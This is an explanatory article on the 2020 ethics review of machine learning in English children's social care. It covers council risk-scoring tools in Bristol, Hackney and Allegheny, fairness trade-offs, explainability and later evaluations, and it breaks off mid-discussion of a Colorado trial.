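# The 2020 ethics review of machine learning in children's social care in England

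## Predictive tools in English councils and the commissioning of the review, to 2019

The *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (2020) is a report on whether English councils may ethically use machine learning in the services that support children in need and protect children at risk of harm. In machine learning, a computer program finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases, without anyone writing every rule by hand. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, led the work. His co-authors were Christina Hitrova of the same institute and Lisa Holmes and Ellie Ott of the Rees Centre, which studies children's social care and education at the University of Oxford. What Works for Children's Social Care, a government-funded evidence centre that has since merged into Foundations, commissioned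 the review, and the Department for Education paid for it.

The 2020 ethics review concluded that councils could justify machine learning only where it met a set of ethical conditions, and that tools which displace care built on human relationships do not meet those conditions. It expressed doubt that the services of the time could meet them for tools that score individual children and families.

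### From referral to care order

Every English council must provide services to children in its area who are "in need". A child is in need under the Children Act 1989 if they are disabled, or are unlikely to reach a reasonable standard of health or development without the council's help. A case usually starts with a referral, for instance from a teacher or police officer. Social workers then assess the child's needs, the parents' capacity to meet them, and the family's wider circumstances. They may close the case or arrange support while the child stays at home.

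Under section 47 of the Act, the council must investigate if it has reason to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Some children then leave home, either under a voluntary agreement (section 20) or because a court makes a care order (section 31) placing them in the council's care.

By the late 2010s this system was under strain. Section 47 investigations rose by 151% between 2006-07 and 2016-17, according to figures cited by Leslie and colleagues, and applications for care orders reached a record in 2017. Three quarters of councils were overspending on children's services. Of 1.5 million children referred between 2014-15 and 2016-17, councils found about 0.4 million not to be in need. Leslie and colleagues use that last figure to ask whether services were reaching the right families. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because councils have to assess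 children to find out whether they need help, and the figure leaves out children whom nobody referred. Still, councils were short of money and staff, so they had an obvious interest in tools that promised to sort cases better.

### What a predictive risk model does

A predictive risk model estimates how likely a particular child or family is to experience a later event. The social work magazine Community Care reported in November 2019 that the Behavioural Insights Team, a former government unit, had worked on one with a council. The team analysed language to predict which cases that social workers had marked for no further action would return within three months and end in a child protection plan or in care.

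In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning in the field, developers would start such a task by collecting old cases whose outcomes they already know. Each case supplies inputs, such as the words in the file, and a label recording whether the case came back. This label is the target variable, which the model learns to predict. The algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers test it on other old cases that they held back. Given a new case, the model then estimates the chance that the case will come back.

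Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 1,000 closed cases will return, and that such a model flags 100 cases, 20 of them correctly. The model then wrongly flags 80 families as high risk (false positives) and misses ten cases that return (false negatives). Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 20%. Its recall, the share of returning cases that it catches, is 67%. It is right about 910 of the 1,000 cases, or 91%, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 97%. A council that wants to miss fewer children can lower the threshold for a flag, but it will then wrongly flag more families.

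Analysts can use such data to describe the past by finding what returning cases had in common, which need not change anyone's file. They can also use it to predict the chance that an open case will return. Software can also recommend an action, for example by simulating what would follow if the council kept the case open or offered a particular service. Leslie and colleagues call these descriptive, predictive and prescriptive analytics, and see complexity and potential impact growing from description to recommendation.

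### What councils had built by 2019

Much of the councils' data work grew out of the Troubled Families Programme, whose first phase began in 2012. Central government paid councils by results for helping families with several problems at once, such as crime, truancy, unemployment and domestic abuse. To claim the money, councils had to know which families qualified. That information was spread across separate databases and files, so councils began to link the records.

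Manchester, for example, bought a database product from IBM in 2012 to find families for the programme, according to *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018), a study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. By 2016 the database combined 16 datasets, and caseworkers used it mainly to look up a family's dealings with public services over the previous five years. Analysts also applied decision trees (models that split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions) to anonymised extracts to predict when a child would be classed as "in need".

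Bristol went further towards scoring individuals. Its staff built a database from 35 sets of records, covering about 54,000 families. They used it to develop a model of child sexual exploitation that gave every young person in the database a score from 0 to 100. The model was trained on data from confirmed victims of the previous two or three years, and the score measured how closely a young person resembled them. One manager insisted to Dencik and colleagues that this was not a prediction that the young person would be exploited. The difference is small, since the council used the highest scores to allocate 243 cases to key workers in a year. The method can also miss victims who do not resemble those whom services had already found.

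The Bristol model counted only facts that raised risk. If a teenager skipped school, her absences would raise her score, but a strong network of adults around her would not lower it. The council relied on the professional who knew her to take that support into account. The council's data scientist worried that a high score could lead a worker to alert the police, and that the police contact could then raise the next score. Staff checked precision and recall every week, but the council had not evaluated how the scores affected decisions or whether the early help worked. It also had not consulted the people who used its services.

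By November 2019 Bristol was defending the system in public. Gary Davies, its head of early intervention, told Community Care that the hub made no decisions but refreshed the "corporate memory" and prompted discussion among professionals. He also credited its analysis with moving £800,000 of resources into the south of the city, where demand had risen. That benefit came from studying demand across an area and is not evidence for the scores given to individual children.

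From 2015 Hackney council, in east London, paid the software company Xantura, which worked with the consultancy EY on an Early Help Profiling System to identify children at risk of neglect or abuse. The developers told Dencik and colleagues that the system stored sensitive data under codes instead of names. The model ran when a defined event occurred, such as a pupil with a worsening record of exclusions and other risk factors punching a teacher. If the estimated risk passed a threshold, a professional received a written report that identified the family. The council did not tell families that it was using their data in this way, arguing that telling them could prejudice the process.

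London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, and EY stated that over 80% of the Hackney households the model ranked most at risk were indeed at risk. Dencik and colleagues objected that judging accuracy also requires knowing how many people were wrongly flagged and what happens to them. The figure measures only precision, so it does not account for the children the model missed.

Hackney council dropped the pilot in October 2019. In a statement reported in the Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge*, it said that the data were more limited than expected and varied in quality, so the system could not provide insights useful enough to justify more money. The council had paid Xantura £361,400. Answers to freedom of information requests by local Liberal Democrats showed that the system had identified seven children who would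 benefit from early help and whom the council had not known about.

It is unclear what the alerts led to. Dencik and colleagues wrote that the alerts had already produced early interventions, but the council said in the Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* that they prompted no action and ran alongside its usual work. If the council was right, the pilot could test whether the model found children, but not whether finding them early helped them.

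Nobody knew how many councils were using similar tools. The Data Justice Lab sent 423 freedom of information requests to public bodies in 2018, mostly to councils, and 96 yielded some information. The researchers counted a reply as successful even if it named only one common program, and the programs named included Microsoft Excel and Google Analytics. The most common product type, found in 19 replies, was risk-based verification, which councils use to decide which benefit claims to check closely. A Guardian investigation in September 2018 gave a firmer minimum for child protection. It found that at least five councils had developed or introduced predictive systems, with data on at least 377,000 people, according to the summary in Privacy International's *English councils adopt predictive analytics to prevent child abuse*.

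### The debate before publication

Supporters pointed to children whom services had failed. Hackney's developers cited Victoria Climbié and Baby P, whose deaths had raised concern that agencies did not share what they knew or act on it. London Councils, which helped to fund the pilot, made the same argument in its *Venture Spotlight*, asking how anyone could protect children without knowing that they were vulnerable. This is a strong argument for letting professionals see one another's records, but a weaker one for going further and using those records to produce a risk score.

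Steve Liddicott, a senior manager in Hackney's children's services, pointed out that a year in care cost around £50,000 per child, so a council could save a good deal by keeping even a few children out of care. At that rate, the payments to Xantura equalled about seven years of care for one child. They could have paid off only if the alerts had changed what happened to families.

Critics focused on how a score would affect the people who read it. Cathy Ashley, chief executive of the Family Rights Group, a charity that advises families involved with children's services, imagined a social worker who believes a child should stay with a mother suffering domestic abuse but then sees an amber warning from the software. The social worker would take the least risky option for fear of being blamed if something went wrong. Ashley told Community Care that the council would then have "institutionalised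 risk aversion". She also feared that a program reading case notes would absorb the prejudices of the people who wrote them.

Keddell and Stanley, also writing in Community Care, asked how a worker could explain to a family that a computer's routine calculation had led to the visit. They thought prediction was relatively benign where it led only to an offer of voluntary help. But they wondered what would happen when a family declined, and whether the refusal would count as another risk factor.

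Some of the doubts came from people close to the review. Holmes saw "mission creep" from Troubled Families, whose focus on risk had led councils towards identifying individual families, and thought councils had done too little to learn from aggregate data which services worked. Michael Sanders, the executive director of What Works, had previously worked at the Behavioural Insights Team and had grown sceptical of the benefits. Sanders wanted to know how much better a model predicted than a social worker, if it was better at all, and added that even a tool that worked very well might be one councils should not use.

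Leading figures in social work held qualified views on predictive tools. Professional Social Work (2019) reported that Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children and families, urged the profession to "get on the front foot" in the ethical debate. Claudia Megele, who chaired the national network of principal children and families social workers, complained of conflicting data about who was doing what and wanted each application to be judged separately. Ashley called predictions about individuals "damaging and dangerous" but accepted that research on large linked datasets had a place. The sharpest disagreement was over scores attached to a named child or family.

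### How the authors went about it

In the Rees Centre's *New project announced*, Vicky Clayton of What Works said the review was commissioned because councils were already using machine learning without a solid ethical framework for deciding when to use it. The partners expected to finish the review in autumn 2019. What Works was also building and testing its own predictive models with six councils, so it had a direct interest in the findings, and it commissioned outside researchers to review the ethics.

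Leslie and colleagues reviewed the literature, compared existing ethical codes and held two meetings. A roundtable at the Alan Turing Institute in July 2019 brought together 31 people from government, councils, universities, charities and companies. In December 2019, the Family Rights Group helped run a workshop with ten family members who had direct experience of children's social care. The workshop participants discussed the recommendations emerging from the literature and the roundtable, and the authors revised them.

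The review states that these methods were not meant to be exhaustive. Ten people reached through one charity can raise objections that professionals overlook, but they cannot show how common those objections are among families. The workshop took place five months after the roundtable and only weeks before publication, so families could amend the recommendations but had little chance to redirect the research.

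The review also did not audit any council's tool. Its account of what happened inside systems in use relied on published studies, including the Data Justice Lab's, and on what councils and companies chose to disclose at the roundtable.

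## January 2020: should machine learning be used at all?

Leslie and colleagues divided the question What Works had set them into three: "Should we be doing this?", "Can we do this right?" and "What is to be done?" On the first, they did not assume that the tools councils already used were legitimate. A team that starts by asking how to make a risk score fair has already accepted that there should be a risk score. Leslie and colleagues therefore worked out what would justify using machine learning at all, and then asked whether conditions in England might rule it out.

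### A framework from two fields

To find those conditions, Leslie and colleagues compared eight codes of social-work ethics with eleven documents on the ethics of AI. The social-work codes came from Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and an international federation. The AI documents, all from 2016 or later, included guidelines from a European Union expert group and the British government's Data Ethics Framework.

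The authors set similar statements side by side and merged them under common headings. Five of the eight social-work codes, for instance, contain a duty to uphold human dignity, and eight of the eleven AI documents contain a duty to let people make free and informed decisions about their own lives. Both duties went under "respect". The comparison produced four values:

- Respect the dignity of each person, including their culture and their plans for their own life.
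- Connect with people openly, and put trust and collaboration first.
- Care for everyone's wellbeing.
- Protect social justice and the public interest, which includes challenging discrimination.

The overlap between the two sets of documents is unsurprising, because both fields borrowed from human rights and bioethics. Modern bioethics grew partly out of the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from poor Black men with syphilis for forty years. Leslie and colleagues see a similar danger in automated systems, which can harm people who do not know the systems are in use. A statistical model also cannot be held accountable for a decision as a social worker can.

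The overlap shows which values professional bodies and expert groups were willing to endorse, but families might not choose the same ones. Merging the statements also hides some differences. For example, five of the social-work codes require practitioners to challenge unjust policies, and the AI documents contain only a loose equivalent.

The values are for deciding whether to use machine learning. The review also derived three practical principles for deciding how to use it: social care should be fair, sustainable and ever-improving; it should support and empower people; and it should be transparent, responsible and accountable. The review added a list of professional virtues, or traits that guide everyday conduct, such as honesty, impartiality and keeping appropriate professional boundaries.

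Leslie and colleagues then drafted a one-page "Commitment to care, collaboration, and understanding" for citizens, social workers, data scientists and civil servants to adopt together. Its signatories would promise to seek the advice of everyone affected, especially people whom institutions have tended to ignore. They would also promise to improve any tools that were not helping, "or else not use them at all". That pledge goes further than most statements of principle because it presents withdrawal as a normal outcome. But Leslie and colleagues set no deadline and named no one to judge whether a tool was helping, so a council could keep a failing model for years while promising to improve it.

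### Can such broad values settle a conflict?

Almost nobody opposes respect or care, but the framework does not rank its four values, so one could object that they give no guidance when they conflict. If a council wanted to add parents' mental-health records to a model used to identify children at risk, respect and connection would count in favour of asking the parents first, while care and protection might count in favour of going ahead without asking.

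Leslie and colleagues want the people involved in each project, including those it affects, to deliberate case by case, but they also give some firmer guidance. The safety of an endangered child is "an inviolable priority", and the practical principles require the informed consent of families unless the law requires action to protect someone from serious harm. For example, if a teacher reports that a child has unexplained injuries, the council has a legal duty to investigate even if the parents want privacy.

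The guidance is much less helpful for screening. Hackney's system processed families' data without telling them, and the council had no particular reason to suspect most of the people in the database. An exception for protecting a person from serious harm does not obviously cover searching thousands of records to find out whether anyone is in danger. So the objection fails when a council already has reason to worry about a child, but it is reasonable against predictive risk models, which councils build to find children they are not yet worried about.

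### Austerity

At the July 2019 roundtable, participants said they had begun exploring machine learning to find families who needed more support, to understand how the care system worked, or to help with existing community safety work. Some asked whether councils were turning to it because they were short of money and staff.

Leslie and colleagues connect this worry with New Public Management, an approach to running public services that decentralises administration and measures performance in numbers. Its critics argue that it has burdened social workers with procedure and left less room for professional judgement and relationships with families. A risk score could make this worse because managers can monitor a number more easily than the trust between a social worker and a mother.

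The review concludes that machine learning is "not ethically permissible" insofar as it works in practice to devalue and weaken care centred on people, families and communities. It adds that this does not mean avoiding machine learning altogether. It also warns that tools can perpetuate injustice when they let managers avoid asking why so many families need help in the first place.

This test depends on how a tool affects care, not on why the council bought it. A council that wanted to save money could pass if the software cut paperwork and its social workers spent the extra time with families, while a richer council could fail if its staff began to defer to the tool's scores. The authors give no measure of when a tool has displaced human care, so a council would need its own, such as the hours that social workers spend with families before and after it adopts the tool.

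### Readiness

Family members at the December 2019 workshop questioned whether the care system's culture, skills and resources could support responsible use of machine learning, especially in decisions about individuals. Leslie and colleagues call this the question of system, organisation and participant readiness.

The review draws on research into why new methods succeed or fail in health and social care. It considers whether a tool fits the values, needs and knowledge of the people who will use it or live with its effects. In the wider system, it examines funding, political leadership, cooperation between agencies and the involvement of families. Within a council, it examines whether staff have the time and skills to adopt something new and whether anyone checks the quality of the results. It also considers whether individual workers and families understand the tool, see it as legitimate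 and can assess its effects over time.

Leslie and colleagues concluded that the state of readiness presented "significant challenges" to the ethically justifiable development and use of tools that affect individuals. Going ahead too early could harm families. They did not think the obstacles were permanent, since councils can train staff, build partnerships and involve families.

The review acknowledged that a thorough answer needed research that nobody had done. It did not measure any council's readiness or set a pass mark. Some of the factors on its map also predict whether staff will adopt a tool, which is different from whether they should. Enthusiasm among managers, for example, would help a bad model spread as easily as a good one.

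Services were still under heavy strain in 2026. Councils in England were caring for 82,910 children, according to *Council chiefs funding call as figures reveal 83,000 children in care* (Eichler, 2026). In April 2026, Amber Dellar examined the market for care placements in *Fixing the children's social care market*, a report from the Institute for Government, an independent think tank. The local government workforce had shrunk by 27% since December 2010, and the cuts had probably fallen hardest on back-office staff, including analysts. Many councils appeared to lack the data skills to plan ahead.

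Basic facts were missing too. The latest available figures on siblings in care dated from 2016, and councils recorded children's needs inconsistently. Much of the data councils used to forecast demand showed only where children had been placed, which may not have been where they needed to be. The Institute for Government was writing about forecasting demand for placements and did not assess predictive risk models. But forecasting how many children will need foster care is less ambitious than predicting what will happen to one child, so councils that struggle to forecast demand are unlikely to be ready to use predictive risk models.

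The government had started to respond, with £2.4 billion up to 2028-29 for a programme that includes earlier help for families and new child protection teams. But in November 2026 the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* warned that many of the changes would take time to produce results and that other reforms were competing for councils' capacity. Its chapter on finances added that emergency support was trapping some councils in a debt "doom spiral". There is therefore still good reason for the doubts about readiness raised in 2020.

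### Inequality

Readiness can improve, but Leslie and colleagues also make an argument that would apply even to a well-run council with skilled staff. It starts from the fact that poor families are far more likely than others to come into contact with children's social care. According to the Institute for Government, children in Blackpool and Stoke-on-Trent were about six times as likely to be in care in 2025 as those in Richmond, a much less deprived London borough.

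According to this argument, a model learns from records of past cases, in which signs of poverty often accompany the outcome it has to predict. To predict well, the model therefore has to give higher scores to families who show those signs, which in some places also track ethnicity. Social workers then look more closely at those families and create more records about them, which developers may use to train the next model. Children in richer families, about whom councils hold less data, become easier to miss.

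Suppose council records show harm to 15 of every 1,000 children in a poor area and 5 of every 1,000 in a rich one. Harm might be equally common in both areas, at 20 per 1,000, with services finding 15 cases in the poor area and 5 in the rich one. Or it might be three times as common in the poor area, at 30 per 1,000 against 10, with services finding half the cases in each. The records would be the same either way. A model that fits them will predict that children in the poor area are three times as likely to suffer harm, and it will look accurate when tested on other records from the same council.

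Accuracy against council records therefore cannot show that a model is fair. But differences in scores may partly reflect real differences in harm, so the argument does not establish that they are all unjust.

Defenders of predictive tools can reply that social workers are biased too. Leslie and colleagues themselves cite research showing that social workers give too much weight to vivid information and to whatever they heard first or last, and are slow to change their minds about a family. They also report that in the United States, actuarial tools, which combine risk factors chosen and weighted through statistical research, have performed about as well as social workers' judgement and sometimes better.

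This is a fair challenge to anyone who compares a flawed model with an ideal social worker. But the studies behind it date from 1989 to 2003 and did not test machine learning in English councils. A tool that is more accurate on average may still not treat poor families more fairly, and a model trained on past decisions may learn the biases of the people who made them. It would be more useful to compare social workers who see a score with similar workers who do not, and to check both what happens to the children and which families come under suspicion.

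It also matters what a council does with a score. An investigation by a social worker can frighten and stigmatise a family, while an offer of childcare or debt advice might be welcome. Leslie and colleagues do not separate these two uses in this part of their argument. If the help is useful and voluntary, giving high scores to poor families could reduce inequality, because more help would reach them.

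For that to work, families have to be able to refuse without the refusal counting against them, a worry Keddell and Stanley had raised. Councils also need to have help to offer. According to the Institute for Government, the share of councils' children's services spending that went to preventive services, such as children's centres and youth work, fell from 32% in 2009-10 to 6% in 2024-25. Where a council has little support to give, a score meant to trigger an offer of help can easily become another reason to investigate.

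Researchers also disagree about whether poverty causes maltreatment. Leslie and colleagues write that deprivation predicts maltreatment because the two are correlated, but does not by itself cause it. Bywaters and colleagues, whose work on inequality in child welfare they cite, treat poverty as a contributory cause of abuse and neglect. The two positions are closer than they seem, because poverty could raise the risk across a population, for instance by putting parents under stress, even though most poor parents never harm their children.

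The effect of poverty on maltreatment is difficult to isolate. The Canadian study *Examining the Relationship between Economic Hardship and Child Maltreatment* points out that many of the things that make poverty more likely also make maltreatment more likely. Economic shocks provide better evidence, because a recession can cut the incomes of families who were previously doing well. *COVID-19—What Price Do Children Pay?* lists studies from Ohio, Pennsylvania and South Korea in which maltreatment rose with recession, unemployment or economic crisis. It also lists another American study, on unemployment and food stamps, which found effects that varied from state to state. These findings suggest that poverty contributes to maltreatment, but a recession may also change how often people report it.

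If poverty is one cause of harm to children, then some of the higher risk scores in poor areas reflect real danger rather than prejudice. Councils and the government could also prevent some of that harm by relieving poverty. A social worker cannot tell from a risk score whether a family needs rent money, treatment for addiction or protection from a violent partner.

Leslie and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that responsible data scientists may need to change what they are working on when unjust social conditions correlate strongly with the inputs that predict an outcome. They could study why those conditions arose, so that governments can change policy, or redefine the target variable around improvements in how families function and in children's health and development.

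Because poverty and care are linked in England, the rule would apply to almost any model that scores individual families for risk. Predicting which families will do well instead would not remove that link, since the model would probably still give poor families worse results, but it could direct attention towards what helps them. Councils would then need to know which services each family had received and what happened afterwards. Leslie and colleagues cite a project with nineteen councils, which found that they often did not record services systematically.

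## January 2020: what responsible design and use would require

For their second question, "Can we do this right?", Leslie and colleagues supposed that a council had already justified using machine learning. They then traced a predictive risk model from its training records to the social worker who reads its output. They called their standards exceptionally demanding for tools that assess individuals, and took no position on whether anyone could meet them. A tool has to meet the standards at every stage, so a mathematically sound model trained on bad records would still fail.

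### The records

The training data should be representative, relevant, recent and accurately measured. Representative data reflect the population on which the council will use the model. Council records are not representative, because they hold much more about poor families than about rich ones. Gathering more of the same records would not correct this. Developers could try to rebalance the data, but they would need information on the whole population's incomes, housing and health, which is often missing.

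Some outcomes are also missing from the data. If a council receives 1,000 referrals and investigates 400, it learns something about what was happening in those 400 homes and much less about the other 600. When a model is trained only on the investigated cases, its training data leave out the harm that the council failed to look into, and developers cannot easily check its predictions for the children the council turned away. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

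Relevant data bear on the outcome and give a rounded picture of the family. Most tools, like Bristol's, count only what has gone wrong. One council told the July 2019 roundtable that its social workers had asked for their tool to show families' strengths as well. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a similar shift among researchers who study how people use computers in child welfare. It cites a review of American tools that predicted maltreatment partly from how cooperative a family was with caseworkers, so a parent who distrusted social workers could look more dangerous. To record strengths, however, councils would have to collect more information about families they already watch closely, and Leslie and colleagues accept that someone could misuse it.

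Developers would have to keep updating a model because the records used to train it describe past services. In American studies, a parent's own childhood in foster care helps to predict abuse or neglect of their children. If foster care improves, that link should weaken, but a model trained on earlier records will keep giving higher scores to parents who grew up in care. English councils also change their thresholds for offering help as demand, budgets and inspection results change.

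Family members at the December 2019 workshop complained that their files contained information they disputed. A model may receive an allegation without the parent's objection, which a social worker might at least find in the file. Family members also felt under pressure to praise a service in case they needed another one later. Other errors come from the way staff record and link data. A drop-down menu can turn a hesitant judgement into a firm category, and a mother who changes her surname may end up with two records or with someone else's. A 2014 audit found that police forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes they should have recorded, and 26% of sexual offences.

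### Choosing what to predict

Councils have no complete record of which children suffered harm, so developers have to train the model on something councils do record, usually a decision such as a referral, an investigation or a placement in care. These decisions depend on the people who make them. In England, 15% of referrals led to a section 47 investigation in 2009-10 and 26% in 2015-16, while the proportion of investigations that substantiated the concern fell by 20%. Leslie and colleagues link the rise to a culture of blame and fear. The predictions of a model trained on investigations from those years would partly reflect how nervous councils had become.

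Removal from home also reflects judgement, though it looks like a firmer sign of danger. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, a study of American risk assessments, cites research in which a worker's opinion of the risk could account for most of the variation in whether children were removed.

An offer of help can also raise a family's next score, much as Bristol's data scientist feared police contact would. Suppose a council offers early help to families with high scores, and its model uses past contact with public services as an input. A mother accepts a parenting class. The class counts as contact, so the family's score rises the next time the model runs, even if the class helped. The council may then offer her more services, which raise the score again.

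Leslie and colleagues considered this problem in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains how it works. When someone reports neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches linked records, including earlier referrals and dealings with the courts and jail, but does not use race as an input. It then estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates.

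The screener normally sees the highest score in the household, on a scale from 1 to 20. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, a high-risk notice replaces the number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to. Reports that meet the legal definition of abuse lead to an investigation whatever the score.

The first version also predicted whether someone would refer the child again. The county dropped that target because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Hostile neighbours, for example, might repeatedly report a family.

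Leslie and colleagues approved of removal as the target variable because call screeners do not decide on removals, so they thought the score would not affect the outcome it predicts. That now looks too generous, because removals usually follow an investigation and the score influences which families the county investigates. Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that the tool had narrowed the gap between Black and white children in the share of referrals that led to removal within three months. The gap fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. This is a welcome result, but it also means that the tool was changing the outcome on which later versions might be trained. The feedback is still weaker than it would be if the model predicted investigations.

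The review would prefer positive outcomes as targets, such as a child's health, happiness and progress at school. But it would also be hard to tell, even from long-term records of each child, whether a service, a new school or a grandparent had made the difference.

### Who bears the errors

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the cases that matter. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which children at an agency in the American Midwest would return to their parents. Their best model using only risk questionnaires was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified just 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not return. The model drew on only 145 cases, and its questionnaires differ from the administrative records used in Allegheny, so the result is weak evidence about the Allegheny tool. But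 it is a good reason to ask for the rate of each type of error separately.

The types of error also matter when a model treats two groups of families differently. In a hypothetical example, a model assesses two groups of 1,000 children each, with 20% at risk in one group and 5% in the other. In both groups, it flags 80% of the children at risk and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | First group | Second group |
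|---|---|---|
| Children at risk | 200 | 50 |
| Rightly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 40 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 30% |

In all, the model misses 50 children who need protection and wrongly flags 175 families. A false negative can leave a child in danger, and a false positive can lead to a traumatic investigation and take a social worker away from another family. Leslie and colleagues regard the balance between these errors as a moral choice that practitioners and families should help to make.

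Whether the model is fair depends on the definition of fairness. It meets two common definitions, because at-risk children have the same chance of being flagged in either group, and safe children have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in either group. It fails a third, which requires flags to be equally reliable, because 67% of flags are right in the first group and only 30% in the second. It also fails a fourth, which requires equal shares of each group to be flagged, because it flags 24% of the first group and 13.5% of the second.

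The conflict comes from the arithmetic:

odds that a flag is right = (share of at-risk children caught ÷ share of other children wrongly flagged) × odds that a child in the group is at risk

For the first group this gives (0.8 ÷ 0.1) × (200 ÷ 800) = 2, or two correct flags for every wrong one. For the second it gives 8 × (50 ÷ 950), or about 0.42 correct flags for every wrong one. If the groups differ in risk and the model wrongly flags anyone, equal error rates must make its flags more reliable for one group than for the other.

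Developers could make the flags equally reliable in both groups by cutting wrong flags in the second group from 95 to 20 while still correctly flagging 40 children. A safe child in the first group would then be almost five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a safe child in the second. If developers instead flagged 240 children in each group, they would have to flag 105 more children in the second, at most ten of them correctly.

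Leslie and colleagues leave the choice of measure to each project team. They want the team to agree on one with the people affected and publish it in advance. They also suggest considering whether each input is fair: whether the person chose it, whether anyone can measure it reliably, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it is causally connected to the outcome. A parent's childhood in care, for example, fails the first test however well it predicts the outcome.

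Consultation can reveal which errors people mind most, but the review does not say who decides when families and social workers disagree. The example also assumes that we know which children are truly at risk, but councils have only their records. The inequality argument therefore applies to all these measures.

### Explaining a score

A social worker who sees only a high risk score cannot compare the reasons for it with what she finds in the home, and the family cannot dispute them. For decisions about individuals, Leslie and colleagues therefore prefer models that people can follow. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so a reader can see how much three earlier referrals contributed. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees. This often makes it more accurate, but its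 complexity makes it hard to trace how any one fact affected the score and can hide inputs that stand in for race or poverty.

The review objects less to opaque models that do not score families. Its example is a 2019 project in which data scientists worked with Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services in England, to identify independent fostering agencies that might need an early inspection. The model used random forests. Ofsted could see which factors mattered overall, such as the results of past inspections, but could not easily see why the model had picked out a particular agency. The distinction is reasonable because inspectors visit fostering agencies anyway, and an unnecessary visit does much less harm than an unnecessary child protection investigation. The agency might still want to know why it had been chosen.

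Leslie and colleagues were more critical of the Allegheny tool on this point. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2018) described a rebuilt version that used random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. Leslie and colleagues objected that the developers had acknowledged the worry about interpretability but used the complex models anyway, without properly justifying them.

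The objection applies more to that paper than to the tool the county was using when the review came out. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that in November 2018 the county adopted weights estimated by LASSO, a form of regression that discards inputs that add little to the prediction. The review lists LASSO among the interpretable methods.

But a model that an expert can interpret may still be opaque to the people who use it. The same group of developers used LASSO for a similar tool in Colorado. Workers there knew what kinds of information went into the score, but nobody told them why a particular child's score was high. The developers had also agreed with the county not to disclose which of several hundred possible inputs the model had kept. This falls well short of the screen Leslie and colleagues asked for, which would show the factors behind each result, how uncertain it was and how often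 the tool went wrong.

### What workers do with a score

People who trust a machine too much may ignore evidence that contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. It is most likely when the machine is usually right and its users are busy, and both could easily be true in a council that buys a tool to relieve overworked staff. Fear of blame can have a similar effect. A former social worker at the roundtable warned that a high score could lead colleagues to keep a case open longer than necessary and damage their relationship with the family.

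People can also trust a machine too little. Those who know a subject well tend to discount outside advice, and many people dislike the idea of an algorithm making moral decisions even when the results are good. One public servant told the roundtable that social workers had not used the risk scores in their tools. They got the most help from the information gathered alongside the scores, such as school attendance, which they could discuss with families. A company that built such tools said councils were often excited at first to have everything in one place. These are a few people's accounts, although the public servant's drew on case audits as well as conversations with staff.

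Leslie and colleagues recommended tools that bring information together and leave the choice of action to the worker. They also wanted training to include examples of the model's mistakes and wanted workers to remain accountable for their decisions. Allegheny's high-risk notice goes against the first recommendation because it makes an investigation the default.

Later research in Allegheny found that workers took the scores into account but did not always follow them. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an earlier study in which call screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but screeners were less likely to follow the tool when a technical fault caused it to show the wrong score. Cheng and Chouldechova, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely to send a referral for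 investigation, even at the same score, so a family's chance of a visit could depend partly on who was on duty.

There is some evidence that workers correct for bias. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' decisions in Allegheny with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is hypothetical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Beforehand, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points.

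The change came mainly among high-risk referrals, so the default that fits poorly with the review's advice may have produced much of the benefit. The study deserves some caution because developers of the tool co-wrote it, and because some other change in the county could have affected Black and white families differently. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2016, which makes that explanation less likely.

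A randomised trial can address that problem more directly. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran one in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For families chosen at random, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20, based on the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. The software showed no score for the other families. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions when it was available.

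Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records from across the state, so they did not have to assume that the agency's own decisions were correct. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068). They were also 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

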